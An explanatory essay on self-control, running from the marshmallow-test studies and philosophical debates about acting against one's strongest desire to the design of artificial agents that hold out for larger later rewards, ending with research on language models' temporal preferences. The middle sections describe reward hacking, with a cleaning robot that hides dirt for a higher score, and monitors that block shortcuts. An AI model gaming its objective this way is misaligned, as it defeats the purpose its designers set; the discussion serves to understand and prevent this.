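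In 2018, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan studied a broader sample, concentrating on 552 children whose mothers hadn't completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four predicted an achievement score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at age 15. This association was roughly half as large as in the original work, and it shrank by about two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of what remained came from the difference between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't, so it can't have much to do with resisting temptation for a long time.

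In 2024 Jessica Sperber, Watts and others followed up 702 participants from the same project at age 26. Waiting time correlated at 0.17 with educational attainment and −0.17 with body mass index, so it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in each. After adjusting for background, they found almost no statistically significant associations with achievement, health or behaviour. The test therefore predicted adult life poorly, but this doesn't show that self-control is unimportant, because how long a four-year-old waits for a sweet may be a poor measure of it.

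Waiting also depends on whether the child believes the experimenter. Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested this in 2013 with 28 children aged three to five. An adult twice promised to fetch better materials for an art project. She brought them for half the children, but came back empty-handed and apologised to the other half. Then she offered one marshmallow immediately or two if the child waited. Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Those with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes on average, and only one lasted the full 15.

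The broken promises might have made the children upset or less willing to please the adult. But in 2016 Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata found that children also waited less after merely watching an adult behave in an untrustworthy way towards someone else.

A child who doubts the promise can do better by eating the marshmallow early. Suppose each minute of waiting is unpleasant enough to offset a twentieth of a marshmallow. If the adult is honest, there is a 20 per cent chance that she will return in any given minute, and if she isn't, she will never bring the second marshmallow. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if

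0.2 × (chance that she is honest) > 0.05

so the child should stop once she puts that chance below 25 per cent. Every minute without a return makes honesty less likely. A child who starts out 90 per cent sure should wait 15 minutes before giving up. One who starts at 50 per cent should wait 5, and one who starts at 20 per cent should eat the marshmallow straight away. All three children like marshmallows equally and dislike waiting equally.

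When a child who planned to wait eats the marshmallow after five minutes, she has learnt since making her plan that the adult still hasn't come back. Her choice therefore isn't a preference reversal, though it may look as if temptation has overcome her. Joseph Kable and Joseph McGuire made this argument in 2013 about people who abandon a wait of unknown length. In many everyday cases, such as waiting for a bus or for a diet to work, the longer the wait has lasted, the longer the rest of it is likely to be.

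To find out which children have trouble with self-control, an experimenter would need to know what each child expected at the start and when the child gave up waiting. A child who still thought the adult would soon return, and still judged two marshmallows worth the wait, would be a much better example of giving in to temptation than one who had stopped believing the promise.

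## Can an agent act against its strongest present desire?

A child who trusts the adult's promise may for a while want the marshmallow more than anything else and still leave it on the plate. Most people think they have done something similar. Philosophers call this synchronic self-control, which means acting against one's strongest desire while it is still the strongest. Choosing a restaurant without burgers doesn't count, because it deals with the desire before it arises.

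Julia Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, sets out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true. They apply to Sally, a dieter whose friends are ordering key lime pie:

1. If Sally most strongly desires to eat the pie and believes she is free to, she will try to eat it, if she does anything intentionally at all.
2. For the next few minutes, Sally most strongly desires to eat the pie and is free to do so.
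3. During those minutes, Sally intentionally doesn't eat it.

In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) calls the claim that agents always act on their strongest present desire the Law of Desire. This law seems to make willpower either impossible or unnecessary. If Sally is on a diet and most wants pie, she will eat it, whereas if she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do that without any willpower.

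An agent that always takes the option it values most can't act against its strongest present desire. In the value-based model, a dieter who deliberately orders the salad values it more at that moment, so the burger isn't what she most wants. Random noise in her choice can make her order the salad when she values the burger more, but this is luck, because her belief that she should eat the salad doesn't cause it. Letting her choose how hard to resist doesn't change this, because she makes the effort only if she values it more than giving in.

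### Changing what one most wants

*Frog and Toad Lose Control* (Smith and Kennett 2009, first published in 1996) borrows a scene from a children's story in which Frog and Toad can't stop eating cookies, and Frog says they need willpower. They care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, but the smell of the cookies makes the pleasure more vivid. At this moment they most want another cookie, so they have no stronger desire that could lead them to stop themselves.

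Smith and Kennett answer that staying in control needn't involve doing anything. Suppose Frog finds himself picturing the cookies as lumps of fat that will curdle in his stomach. He didn't decide to picture this, but the image connects the cookies with his desire for health, and he stops wanting them. The Law of Desire still holds, because it applies only to what people do intentionally. Smith and Kennett (1997), in *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional*, claim that all synchronic self-control works this way.

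The main objection is that people experience willpower as something they do. Sripada imagines Frog urging himself to resist the desire, which would be pointless if he could only wait for a helpful image. A sudden stomach ache would also stop Frog from eating, and nobody would call that self-control. Smith and Kennett can reply that Frog has a reliable disposition to think of fat at such times, perhaps because he trained himself to. That distinguishes his case from luck, but he still can't summon the thought at will. Watzl, in *Self-control*, points out that seeing a red dot also depends on a reliable capacity, yet people don't see things on purpose.

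Mele (1998) defends a more active kind of self-control. In one of his examples, Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he ought to be painting the shed. He tells himself to get off his butt and paint it, and he does. Suppose his desire to watch has a strength of 8 and his desire to paint a strength of 6. His desire to give himself the order might have a strength of only 2, but he can give it without missing any golf, so this desire only has to outweigh his desire to keep quiet, which might be 1. If the order then draws his attention to the shed and raises his desire to paint to 9, he gets up.

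Mele thinks desires don't always pass on their full strength to related desires. Ian's strong desire to watch golf therefore need not give him an equally strong desire to keep quiet, even though giving the order threatens his viewing. His attention is on the golf, not on the advantages of keeping quiet, and when he thinks of giving the order, he pictures his wife's surprise at the painted shed.

By the time Ian gets up, he most wants to paint. Sripada objects that people can also resist a desire while it is still their strongest. For example, Mike, who has feared dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child, is sitting on his boss's sofa when a Labrador walks in and paws at his legs. For several minutes he most wants to flee, but he thinks fleeing would damage his relationship with his boss, so he forces himself to stay.

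Sripada argues that, on Mele's view, Mike would have to start fleeing before he could order himself back. Haas thinks this is somewhat unfair, because Mele allows that some self-commands come before any movement. But she agrees that Mele can't explain how Mike holds out for minutes against a desire that remains his strongest. Mele could deny that the desire to flee remains Mike's strongest. Mike might be terrified throughout and still want to stay slightly more than he wants to flee.

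### Blocking a desire that remains the strongest

To explain Mike's case as described, Sripada divides the mind into two systems. The deliberative system weighs reasons and judges what would be best, while the emotional system produces fears and cravings. Only the deliberative system can exert willpower, and only its desires count for or against doing so. Mike's fear therefore does not count against using willpower, even though it is his strongest desire.

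Suppose the fear has a strength of 9 and his desire to stay a strength of 5. If only their relative strength mattered, he would act on the fear. But his desire to stay also triggers a regulatory process, and if this process can block any emotional desire weaker than 10, he stays on the sofa. Sripada (2020) later based a similar account on research into cognitive control, breaking self-control down into elementary actions that stop cravings and emotions from taking effect.

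A defender of the Law of Desire might count the power of this process as part of the desire that started it, which would make staying Mike's strongest desire after all. Sripada compares this to crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift a heavy load. The driver's desire makes him press the button, but the forklift lifts the load. In another of Sripada's examples, Sally refuses the pie on Monday. On Tuesday someone slips her a pill that weakens her regulatory process, and she eats the pie, although her desire to keep to her diet is just as strong. He concludes that the Law of Desire covers only direct contests between desires.

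This differs from the expected value of control theory, in which the appeal of giving in affects how much control a person exerts. But the difference is hard to test, because Sripada allows that a man who expects to try to resist a pie and fail might eat it straight away to avoid the distress of struggling. People could therefore try less hard to resist stronger cravings under either theory.

Sripada's division between the systems may also be too sharp. Mele gives the example of a boy who joins a burglary although he judges it best not to. The boy has to master his fear to pick the lock, so he seems to use willpower against his own judgement.

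Haas objects that Sripada has no rule for settling conflicts between the systems, so Sally could set out both to eat the pie and not to eat it. This seems a little harsh, because Sripada does say that the outcome depends on whether the regulatory process is strong enough. Haas's better argument is that scientific models of decision-making already include a rule for settling such conflicts, and that this rule does not allow an override.

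### Letting one system decide

Haas describes three systems for valuing actions. A hardwired system makes an agent approach rewards and withdraw from threats. A deliberative system works through possible sequences of actions and their results, like a chess player thinking several moves ahead. A habitual system stores how well past actions turned out, so a commuter can take her usual route home without comparing alternatives.

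Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its valuation is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then takes over, and the others shut down. Suppose the dieter is in an unfamiliar restaurant, and the hardwired system's estimate is too low to matter:

| System | Value of burger | Value of salad | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 9 | 4 | 0.6 |
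| Deliberative | 5 | 7 | 0.8 |

The deliberative system determines her choice because it is more accurate here, so she orders the salad. The habitual system gives the burger a 9, the highest value in the table, but this doesn't affect her choice. In her regular café, where the habitual system might be more accurate, she would order the burger.

On Haas's account, the agent in the unfamiliar restaurant acts on her strongest present desire, barring accidents. Once the habitual system has lost, its valuation is no longer active, so her strongest desire is for whatever the winning system assigns the highest value. Haas therefore disagrees that she resists a desire of strength 9.

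Haas's evidence comes partly from experiments in which researchers teach an animal to work for food, then overfeed it so that the food loses its appeal. An animal that stops working seems to be thinking ahead to the result, while one that carries on seems to be acting out of habit. Researchers have found both patterns in people and other animals. Haas also cites studies of brain damage suggesting that the systems can work separately.

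This is good evidence that there are several systems and that control passes between them, but weaker evidence that the losing systems shut down completely. Haas acknowledges that there are other proposals for the rule that determines which system takes control. She also acknowledges evidence that the systems influence one another, though she thinks they do so before the final competition. Sripada could also accept that one system wins and add that a further process can block the action it selects. The overfeeding experiments don't test for such a process.

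According to Haas, people can still control very strong desires, and they will do it better if they understand how their minds settle conflicts. In this model, the dieter could eat somewhere new, where her habits are a poor guide. In *Weakness of Will* (2014), Haas had already traced different kinds of lapse to poor interactions between the same three systems, though the person lapsing can't tell these kinds apart.

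### Redirecting attention

Watzl thinks people can resist a preference without any special source of motivation. His example is Christina, who has resolved to go for a run but stops outside a pastry shop and now prefers a cookie. Before she can eat one, her preference has to direct her attention to the cookies and their appeal, and she can interfere at that step. Watzl cites an experiment in which the time people spent looking at each of two images largely predicted their choice, and still had a large effect after the researchers controlled for how much people liked the images.

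Christina can want the cookie most and still not want to attend to it. Watzl compares her to a shopper who wants cookies more than laundry detergent but would rather look for the detergent, because she hasn't found it yet. Similarly, someone picking up a coin has to move her fingers in a certain way but needn't want to move them that way. If Christina thinks about her last holiday because she judges that the run is better, she can keep her preference for the cookie from leading her to eat it. She may never take a step towards the shop, so the account also covers people who, like Mike, don't begin to give in.

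Christina also has to know what to attend to. Watzl notes that children in Mischel's experiments who thought about the treats gave up sooner, even when they thought about the two they would get for waiting.

Christina may no longer prefer the cookie once she stops thinking about it. Watzl draws on a theory by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which people form preferences by focusing on particular features of their options. If that theory is right, a change of focus could change her preference. If it did, she would resemble Ian, who gets up only once painting is what he most wants. Watzl can answer that she keeps a standing preference for the cookie, much as a sleeping person can still prefer tea to coffee. That answer leaves open whether a standing preference counts as her strongest desire.

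### What "strongest" means

Some economists define an agent's preferences by its choices. If "strongest desire" likewise means the desire that a person acts on, the Law of Desire is true by definition. Sally's refusal would prove that she most wanted to refuse, and no experiment could show otherwise. Her strongest desire would also not explain why she refused. Watzl rejects the definition because preferences should explain choices, and choices are only evidence of preferences.

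Other definitions give different answers:

| Meaning of "strongest desire" | Can a person act against it? |
|---|---|
| The desire she acts on | No, by definition |
| The desire she feels most intensely | Yes, as Mike may do |
| The highest value in any of her systems | Yes, even in Haas's model |
| The highest value in the winning system | No, unless something blocks the action |
| The desire with the most power to move her, measured separately from this choice | Depends on the evidence |

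Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "strongest desire" means. Someone who counted the burger's 9 as the dieter's strongest desire could agree with Haas about everything that happened in the dieter's mind. But Haas and Sripada also have a factual disagreement about whether a separate process can stop a desire that would otherwise control action.

To settle this question, researchers need a way to measure a desire's strength without looking at whether the person gives in. Sripada uses feelings as evidence, citing exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear. A man with a severe fear of heights might climb down a fire escape in a harness while rating his distress above 80 out of 100. Sripada infers that he most wants to stop. Mele replies that distress is not motivation, and that after a dozen sessions the man may want to continue slightly more than he wants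 to stop.

People's own ratings of their desires have a similar problem. In Wilhelm Hofmann's week-long study of everyday temptations, participants who tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible" succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Either they often acted against their strongest desires, or they often misjudged which desires were strongest.

Effort might be a better measure of how strong a desire is. Experimenters could find out how hard Sally will squeeze a handle to get pie when she isn't dieting, and how hard she will squeeze to keep to her diet when there is no pie to tempt her. They could also look for bodily signs she can't easily control, such as pupil size, that vary with the effort she makes for each. If these signs proved reliable, experimenters could use them to measure the strength of both desires while she was refusing the pie.

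If Mele or Haas is right, Sally's desire for the pie should be weaker than her desire to resist it whenever she deliberately holds out. Sripada predicts that it can remain stronger for minutes at a time, and that disrupting the regulatory process would make her give in without changing either desire. The stimulation experiment in which people took immediate rewards more often, but didn't rate them as more attractive, comes close to testing this. However, it relied on ratings, which may not measure how strongly a desire motivates someone. If Sally held out while an independent measure showed that she still wanted the pie more, the Law of Desire would be false, and so would the claim that people always choose what they value most.

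## Building agents that hold out for a larger later reward

Researchers have to infer what Sally most wants from ratings, effort or pupil size. The designer of a simple artificial agent can look up the value it gives each option at the moment of choice, and so can often tell why it took an early reward. Nobody writes down such values for a large neural network, so its choices are harder to explain, but the possible causes are much the same.

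Take an agent that can have 1 unit at any step, which ends the task, or leave it alone for 20 steps and then collect 10. Computer scientists call the δ of an exponential discounter its discount factor and usually write it as γ. For an agent of this kind, waiting at the start is worth

10 × γ^20

which is more than 1 only if γ exceeds about 0.891. An agent above that threshold has no reason to change its mind halfway, because the 10 becomes more valuable to it with every step.

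### Four reasons to take the early reward

An agent might take the early reward because of its discounting, a wrong estimate, noise in its choices, or its objective. The table gives at least one example of each.

| Cause | Value of the early reward | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting (γ = 0.85) | 1 | 0.39 |
| Inconsistent discounting (hyperbolic, k = 1 per step) | 1 | 0.48 |
| Wrong estimate (γ = 0.95, agent expects 2 instead of 10) | 1 | 0.72 |
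| Noise (γ = 0.95, correct values) | 1 | 3.58 |
| Objective that favours the shortcut (γ = 0.95) | 12 | 3.58 |

Of these agents, only the hyperbolic one reverses its preference. Two steps before the offer opens, it values the reward of 1 at 0.33 and the reward of 10 at 0.43, so it plans to wait.

Wrong estimates are common early in training. Many learning agents estimate an action's value from the reward it brings plus their current estimate of what comes next. Suppose such an agent starts with every estimate at zero. When it first collects the 10, it learns only that collecting is valuable. Each later success extends that value back one more step, so the agent needs 21 successes before it assigns any value to waiting at the start. If it chooses at random between waiting and grabbing, it will last 20 steps about once in a million attempts.

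An agent with accurate estimates can still grab by accident. Designers often make choices partly random so that the agent tries different actions. A common rule, called softmax, gives

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of waiting − value of grabbing)/τ))

where τ sets the amount of noise. With τ at 1 and γ at 0.95, the agent has a 7 per cent chance of grabbing at the first step. The risk shrinks as the 10 gets closer, but over all 20 steps it adds up to 30 per cent. Halving τ reduces that to about 2 per cent. These lapses are like those of the dieter who values the salad more but sometimes orders the burger.

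The last row of the table shows a different problem, reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective by a route that defeats its purpose. Suppose the designer wants a cleaning robot to remove dirt, which earns 10, but the objective gives 12 for hiding it. The robot's preference for hiding the dirt stays the same before, during and after the job, so it has no self-control problem. Raising γ to 1 would not change its choice, because removing the dirt would then be worth 10, which is still less than 12.

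More patience can even make reward hacking more likely. Suppose that hiding the dirt takes 30 steps and removing it takes 20. With γ at 0.95, the extra ten steps reduce the reward of 12 to 7.2, so the robot removes the dirt. With γ at 0.99, they reduce it only to 10.9, so the robot hides the dirt.

A designer can test for each cause. If an agent that knows the reward for each option reliably takes the shortcut even when both rewards are immediate, the cause is its objective. If it switches to waiting when the designer adds the same delay to both rewards, its discounting is inconsistent. If it makes different choices under identical conditions, its choices are noisy. If it starts to wait once it has experienced the larger reward often enough, its estimates were wrong.

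### Choosing a discount function

The most direct remedy for impatience is to give the agent a different discount function. Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only kind that keeps plans stable if the discount depends only on how far away a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent will keep to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a number αₖ such that

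dᵏₜ = αₖ × d¹ₜ for every t from k onwards

As the agent ages, it may multiply all the remaining weights by the same number, but it must keep their ratios fixed. An agent that counts every reward equally up to step 100 and ignores all later ones meets this condition. An agent that always looks 100 steps ahead doesn't, because at each step it starts counting a reward it previously ignored.

A consistent agent can also become more patient with age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which applies the condition to a working planning agent, describes a consistent discount function that makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Suppose a reward received at age t has weight 1/t². If the 20-step task begins when the agent is 5 steps old, the later reward of 10 is worth only 0.4 relative to an immediate 1, so the agent takes the 1. If the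 task begins at age 10, the 10 is worth 1.1 and the agent waits. At age 5 it would already have planned to wait in a task beginning at age 10, so it never reverses a preference.

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and about nothing later. It can take a reward of 1/2 now, or wait and take 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At each step it prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

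If the first agent knows that it is inconsistent, it can treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a policy that none of them would want to depart from. This example has two such policies, one that takes the reward at odd steps and one that takes it at even steps. They begin by earning 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, and the agent can choose the better one. This design is the closest to Ainslie's bargaining account. But the agent needs to know exactly how its discounting will change, and if there are several such policies, its successive selves have to settle on the same one. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that economists found a continuum of solutions when they put the β curve into a standard model of economic growth, and that people who foresee their own β discounting still save too little by the standard of an exponential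 discounter.

Lattimore and Hutter see the problem of multiple solutions as another reason to use consistent discounting. Some recent theory does so. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results about a very general learning agent to other discount functions only if they are consistent and fall fast enough. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes on the harder problem of finding stable policies for inconsistent agents. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that the loss from inconsistency is at most the sum of the changes in the agent's weights over time, so small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

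Changing the discount function fits the value-based view, since it gets the agent to wait by making waiting worth more to it. But extra patience is a mistake when the later reward is unreliable, as it is for a child who has good reason to doubt the promise of a second marshmallow. Lattimore and Hutter point out that exponential discounting can represent a constant chance of dying at each step. A constant chance that the 10 will vanish can be treated the same way. With γ at 0.95, the agent does best to take the 1 if that chance is more than about 6 per cent per step.

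### Bringing the later reward forward

Reward shaping leaves the task alone but adds extra rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

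γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, and because the potential is zero at the end of the task, only −Φ(start) remains. Every course of action therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the 20-step task, the potential of each state can be set to the value of waiting from there, with γ at 0.95. The potential is 3.58 at the start and 3.77 one step later. The shaped reward for waiting is then 0.95 × 3.77 − 3.58, which is 0, and the shaped reward for grabbing is 1 − 3.58, or about −2.58. An agent that looks only at its next reward therefore waits, whereas without shaping it would compare 0 with 1 and grab.

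The designer has to supply the foresight instead, because calculating these potentials exactly requires already knowing how good each state is. A rough guess may be enough. In this task, potentials set at 30 per cent of the true values would still make grabbing look worse than waiting at every step. But in a larger task, where the designer doesn't know the best route, even a rough guess may be hard to make.

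A badly chosen bonus for waiting can keep the agent from ever collecting the larger reward. Suppose the designer gives the agent a bonus of 0.6 for every step it waits, and the agent can keep waiting after the reward of 10 becomes available. With γ at 0.95, waiting for ever is worth 12, so the agent never collects the 10. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar result in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learnt to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues traced such bugs to extra rewards that don't come from a potential. An agent gains nothing from potential-based rewards by returning to where it started.

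Shaping also corrects wrong estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its estimates. In the 20-step task, the second learner starts by valuing both actions at 3.58. If it grabs once and replaces its old estimate with the reward it received, it values grabbing at 1 and still values waiting at 3.58. It has then learned to prefer waiting after one mistake, which would otherwise take 21 successes.

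But because shaping is guaranteed not to change the best behaviour, there are problems it can't fix. If the objective gives 12 for the shortcut, taking the shortcut is still best. And if a far-sighted agent has γ at 0.85, shaping based on that factor won't stop it from taking the smaller, earlier reward. The designer could base the potentials and the shaping factor on 0.95 instead. The agent would then wait, but only because the designer had substituted a different level of patience for its own. Shaping is another value-based remedy, like the extra points the dieter's salad earned for fitting her self-image, since both attach a distant benefit to the present choice.

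### Removing the option once

An agent that can wait only by resisting temptation at every step needs to be very reliable. If it has a 99 per cent chance of resisting at each step, and its lapses are independent, its chance of lasting 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

| Reliability at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
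| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Real lapses may not be independent. Suppose half of all 100-step tasks pose no temptation, and in the other half the agent resists 98 per cent of the time at each step. Its average reliability at the first step is still 99 per cent, but it completes 57 per cent of the tasks without a lapse. Researchers therefore need to observe whole sequences as well as single choices. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language models by treating each step as another chance to give in.

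Precommitment replaces all these decisions with one. With γ at 0.95 and 99 per cent reliability at each step, the 20-step task is worth 3.05 to an agent that leaves the smaller reward of 1 available, and 3.58 to one that has removed it. The agent should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to about half a unit of reward at the start to remove that option.

An agent that binds itself also loses the 1 as a fallback. Suppose someone may cancel the 10 at the fifth step, and the agent would hear of it. An unbound agent could then take the 1, while a bound one would get nothing. Binding is still the better choice unless the chance of cancellation is above about 40 per cent. An agent that never lapses would gain nothing by binding itself and could lose the fallback.

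Precommitment helps an agent whose choices are noisy or who knows that its discounting is inconsistent. An agent whose objective favours the shortcut has no reason to bind itself, but a designer who knows about the shortcut can remove it. Removing the shortcut fits all four accounts of self-control, as does avoiding temptation in people.

### Committing to a plan

A designer can also leave the early reward available but stop the agent from reconsidering it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, described an architecture of this kind, based on Bratman's philosophical theory of intention. They were concerned that deliberation takes time, during which the world may change.

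The architecture has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a library of recipes for action. One component works out how to achieve ends the agent has already adopted, while another detects new opportunities. A compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's existing plans. If the option fits, the agent weighs it against any others. If it conflicts with a plan, the agent ignores it unless it meets an override condition, one listed as important enough to justify reconsidering the plan.

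Before the offer opens in the 20-step task, the agent could adopt a plan to wait. At each step, it would notice that it could take the 1, but the filter would discard this option because it conflicts with the plan. The override might make the agent reconsider if it were offered more than 5 units or learned that the 10 was no longer available. A hyperbolic agent with this filter would collect the 10 because it would never compare the two rewards when the 1 looked better. Holton's smoker does much the same when she refuses to reconsider her resolution.

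Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, to show when reconsidering a plan is worth the time. She sets out to fix a dark screen by replacing its tube. If she finds that someone has merely turned down the contrast, she should reconsider. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take more time than the better choice would save. They call her cautious when she reconsiders and bold when she doesn't. A bold Rosie may ignore a spare tube slightly better than the one she brought, which is no fault if comparing them would have kept her from more important work.

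An ideal filter would open only when reconsidering was worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with such a filter could accept every option that passed through it, because the filtering would already have settled the decision. Any practical filter will sometimes trigger needless reconsideration or block worthwhile reconsideration, and reducing one error usually increases the other.

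An agent that must keep reconsidering whether to wait may be right to take the smaller reward at the start. In the 20-step task, waiting stops being worthwhile if the agent reconsiders its plan at every step and loses more than about 0.2 units each time.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores by filling holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their plans before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents tended to do better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent too much time deliberating. The cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because the bold ones missed better holes or kept pursuing holes that had disappeared.

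Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the work in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to manage fuel and could score extra by matching tiles to holes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent outscored the least committed at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. The benefit of commitment grew as the world sped up, then fell. In a faster world, an agent loses more by deliberating, but it also loses more by missing an opportunity.

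Commitment therefore did no harm in Pollack's experiment, even where the world changed quickly. Her filter let through options that seemed important enough, which may explain why she didn't find the reversal that Kinny and Georgeff did. Her fastest world was also so hard that every agent did badly, so it couldn't show much about the value of commitment. In the 20-step task, commitment does harm if someone cancels the reward of 10 and the override doesn't respond, because the agent keeps waiting for a reward that won't come.

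Neither experiment involved temptation, since the agents' preferences never reversed. A newer environment, from *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), comes closer. Its agent earns rewards by following a moving band of light but must also eat and stay hydrated. Salty beans relieve its hunger immediately but dehydrate it later. It can eat them safely if it first finds a hydration bean and keeps it to use when the dehydration comes. This tests whether an agent can carry out a plan across an interruption. But the dehydration is certain and the agent's preferences stay fixed, so the basic version doesn't test how well a plan would survive a change of preference or a rare disaster.

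### Adding a second controller

Some designs follow the view that a separate process overrides impulses. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) describes an agent with two systems that have different rewards. System 1 gets 1 from a donut and 0 from a kale smoothie, while system 2 gets −1 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but its reward falls by ψ, the control cost, for each unit of reward that system 1 gives up. The donut is then worth −1 to system 2 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent chooses kale only if ψ is no more than 2.

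If the agent chooses today what it will eat tomorrow, both systems discount the snack, but system 1 discounts it more. With discount factors γ₁ for system 1 and γ₂ for system 2, the agent chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. Peysakhovich's experiment uses factors of 0.6 and 0.99, so the limit is 3.3.

| Control cost (ψ) | Choice for now | Choice for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Kale | Kale |
| 2.5 | Donut | Kale |
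| 4 | Donut | Donut |

As in Fudenberg and Levine's model, the preference reversal in the middle row doesn't require hyperbolic discounting.

Peysakhovich then put the agent on a grid containing both items and raised ψ to 5, high enough that the agent eats the donut if it starts nearby. Starting from the corner, it walked around the donut to reach the kale instead of taking the shortest path. Its distance from the donut depended on system 1's predictions about later steps. If system 1 predicted that it would control those steps, the agent was penalized for turning away from the donut at every step nearby, so it stayed well away. If system 1 predicted that the agent would go on to the kale, the agent passed one step away from the donut. The agent succeeds by staying out of situations in which it would give in, as people with good self-control seem to do.

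The version with the better-informed system 1 also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that two systems must mean an override. Peysakhovich shows that this agent picks the policy that maximises

V₂ + ψ × V₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the policy to the two systems. This is a weighted sum, much like the one that Berkman and colleagues use for the burger and the salad. The agent's behaviour still differs from that of a chooser with one discount rate. System 1 has a large influence on choices about the near future but very little on choices about the distant future, where system 2's preferences dominate.

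A second controller can also learn the wrong thing. Peysakhovich suggests that a system which learns only from experience will quickly learn that donuts are delicious, but may never connect them with a cost that comes much later. In *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated agent could take a drug reward immediately and be punished afterwards, or wait one step for a better natural reward. The agent had several levels of control, and when the lower levels were in charge, it always took the drug. Steeper discounting at the higher levels also made it more impulsive. The simulation was built to model addiction rather than to design a useful agent, but it suggests that a higher-level system helps only when it is both patient and in control.

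The simplest second controller to build is a monitor that can block the shortcut. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of trying the shortcut at each step, and the monitor blocks 95 per cent of those attempts, the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps without taking it rises from 37 to 95 per cent. A monitor can restrain even an agent whose objective favours the shortcut, but only if it evaluates actions by a better objective. If it uses the same faulty score, it will allow the shortcut too. Monitoring also takes time, and it does harm if it keeps the agent waiting after the larger reward is gone.

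Having two systems also makes an agent's goals harder to infer from its behavior. Peysakhovich generated many paths across the grid and gave them to a program that inferred the agent's goals by assuming it was rational. Because the agent ate the donut whenever it started nearby, the program inferred that the agent liked donuts. An assistant that relied on this inference would bring the agent more donuts, leaving it worse off by system 2's standard. A program that correctly assumed two systems found that only system 1 liked donuts. But Peysakhovich assumes that system 2's rewards are what the agent truly wants, and the agent's paths across the grid could not confirm that.

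## How language-model agents behave when a shortcut is on offer

Peysakhovich's program had to infer an agent's preferences from its path across a grid. Researchers can ask a language model directly, since it is a program trained on large amounts of text to write and follow instructions. A model can also act as an agent when given tools such as a file editor. Some teams have asked models how patient they are or whether they would take a shortcut, and others have observed what agents do when they have to wait or could cheat. So far, models' answers have not reliably predicted their behaviour.

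### What models say about waiting

Psychologists often measure impatience with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Someone who would rather have $11 today than $30 in a week discounts the future steeply. The answers give an estimate of k, the measure of impatience in the hyperbolic formula.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report discount rates (k) for language models that are three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013 per day. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at the human rate, and in about 230 to 615 days at the models' rates.

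This patience wasn't stable. Step-by-step reasoning made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Their main subject, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Choosing a later reward that can't arrive in time doesn't show self-control. Of 29 other models, only some leading commercial ones chose the $20,000 at least 95 per cent of the time when it was the only option that could meet the deadline.

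The same team found a pattern of internal activity in the small model that separates long-term from short-term answers, and changed the model's preference by adding this pattern while it was choosing. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise the chance of one from 50 to 77 per cent in an evenly split model. Adding the pattern a little more strongly made the model's writing worse.

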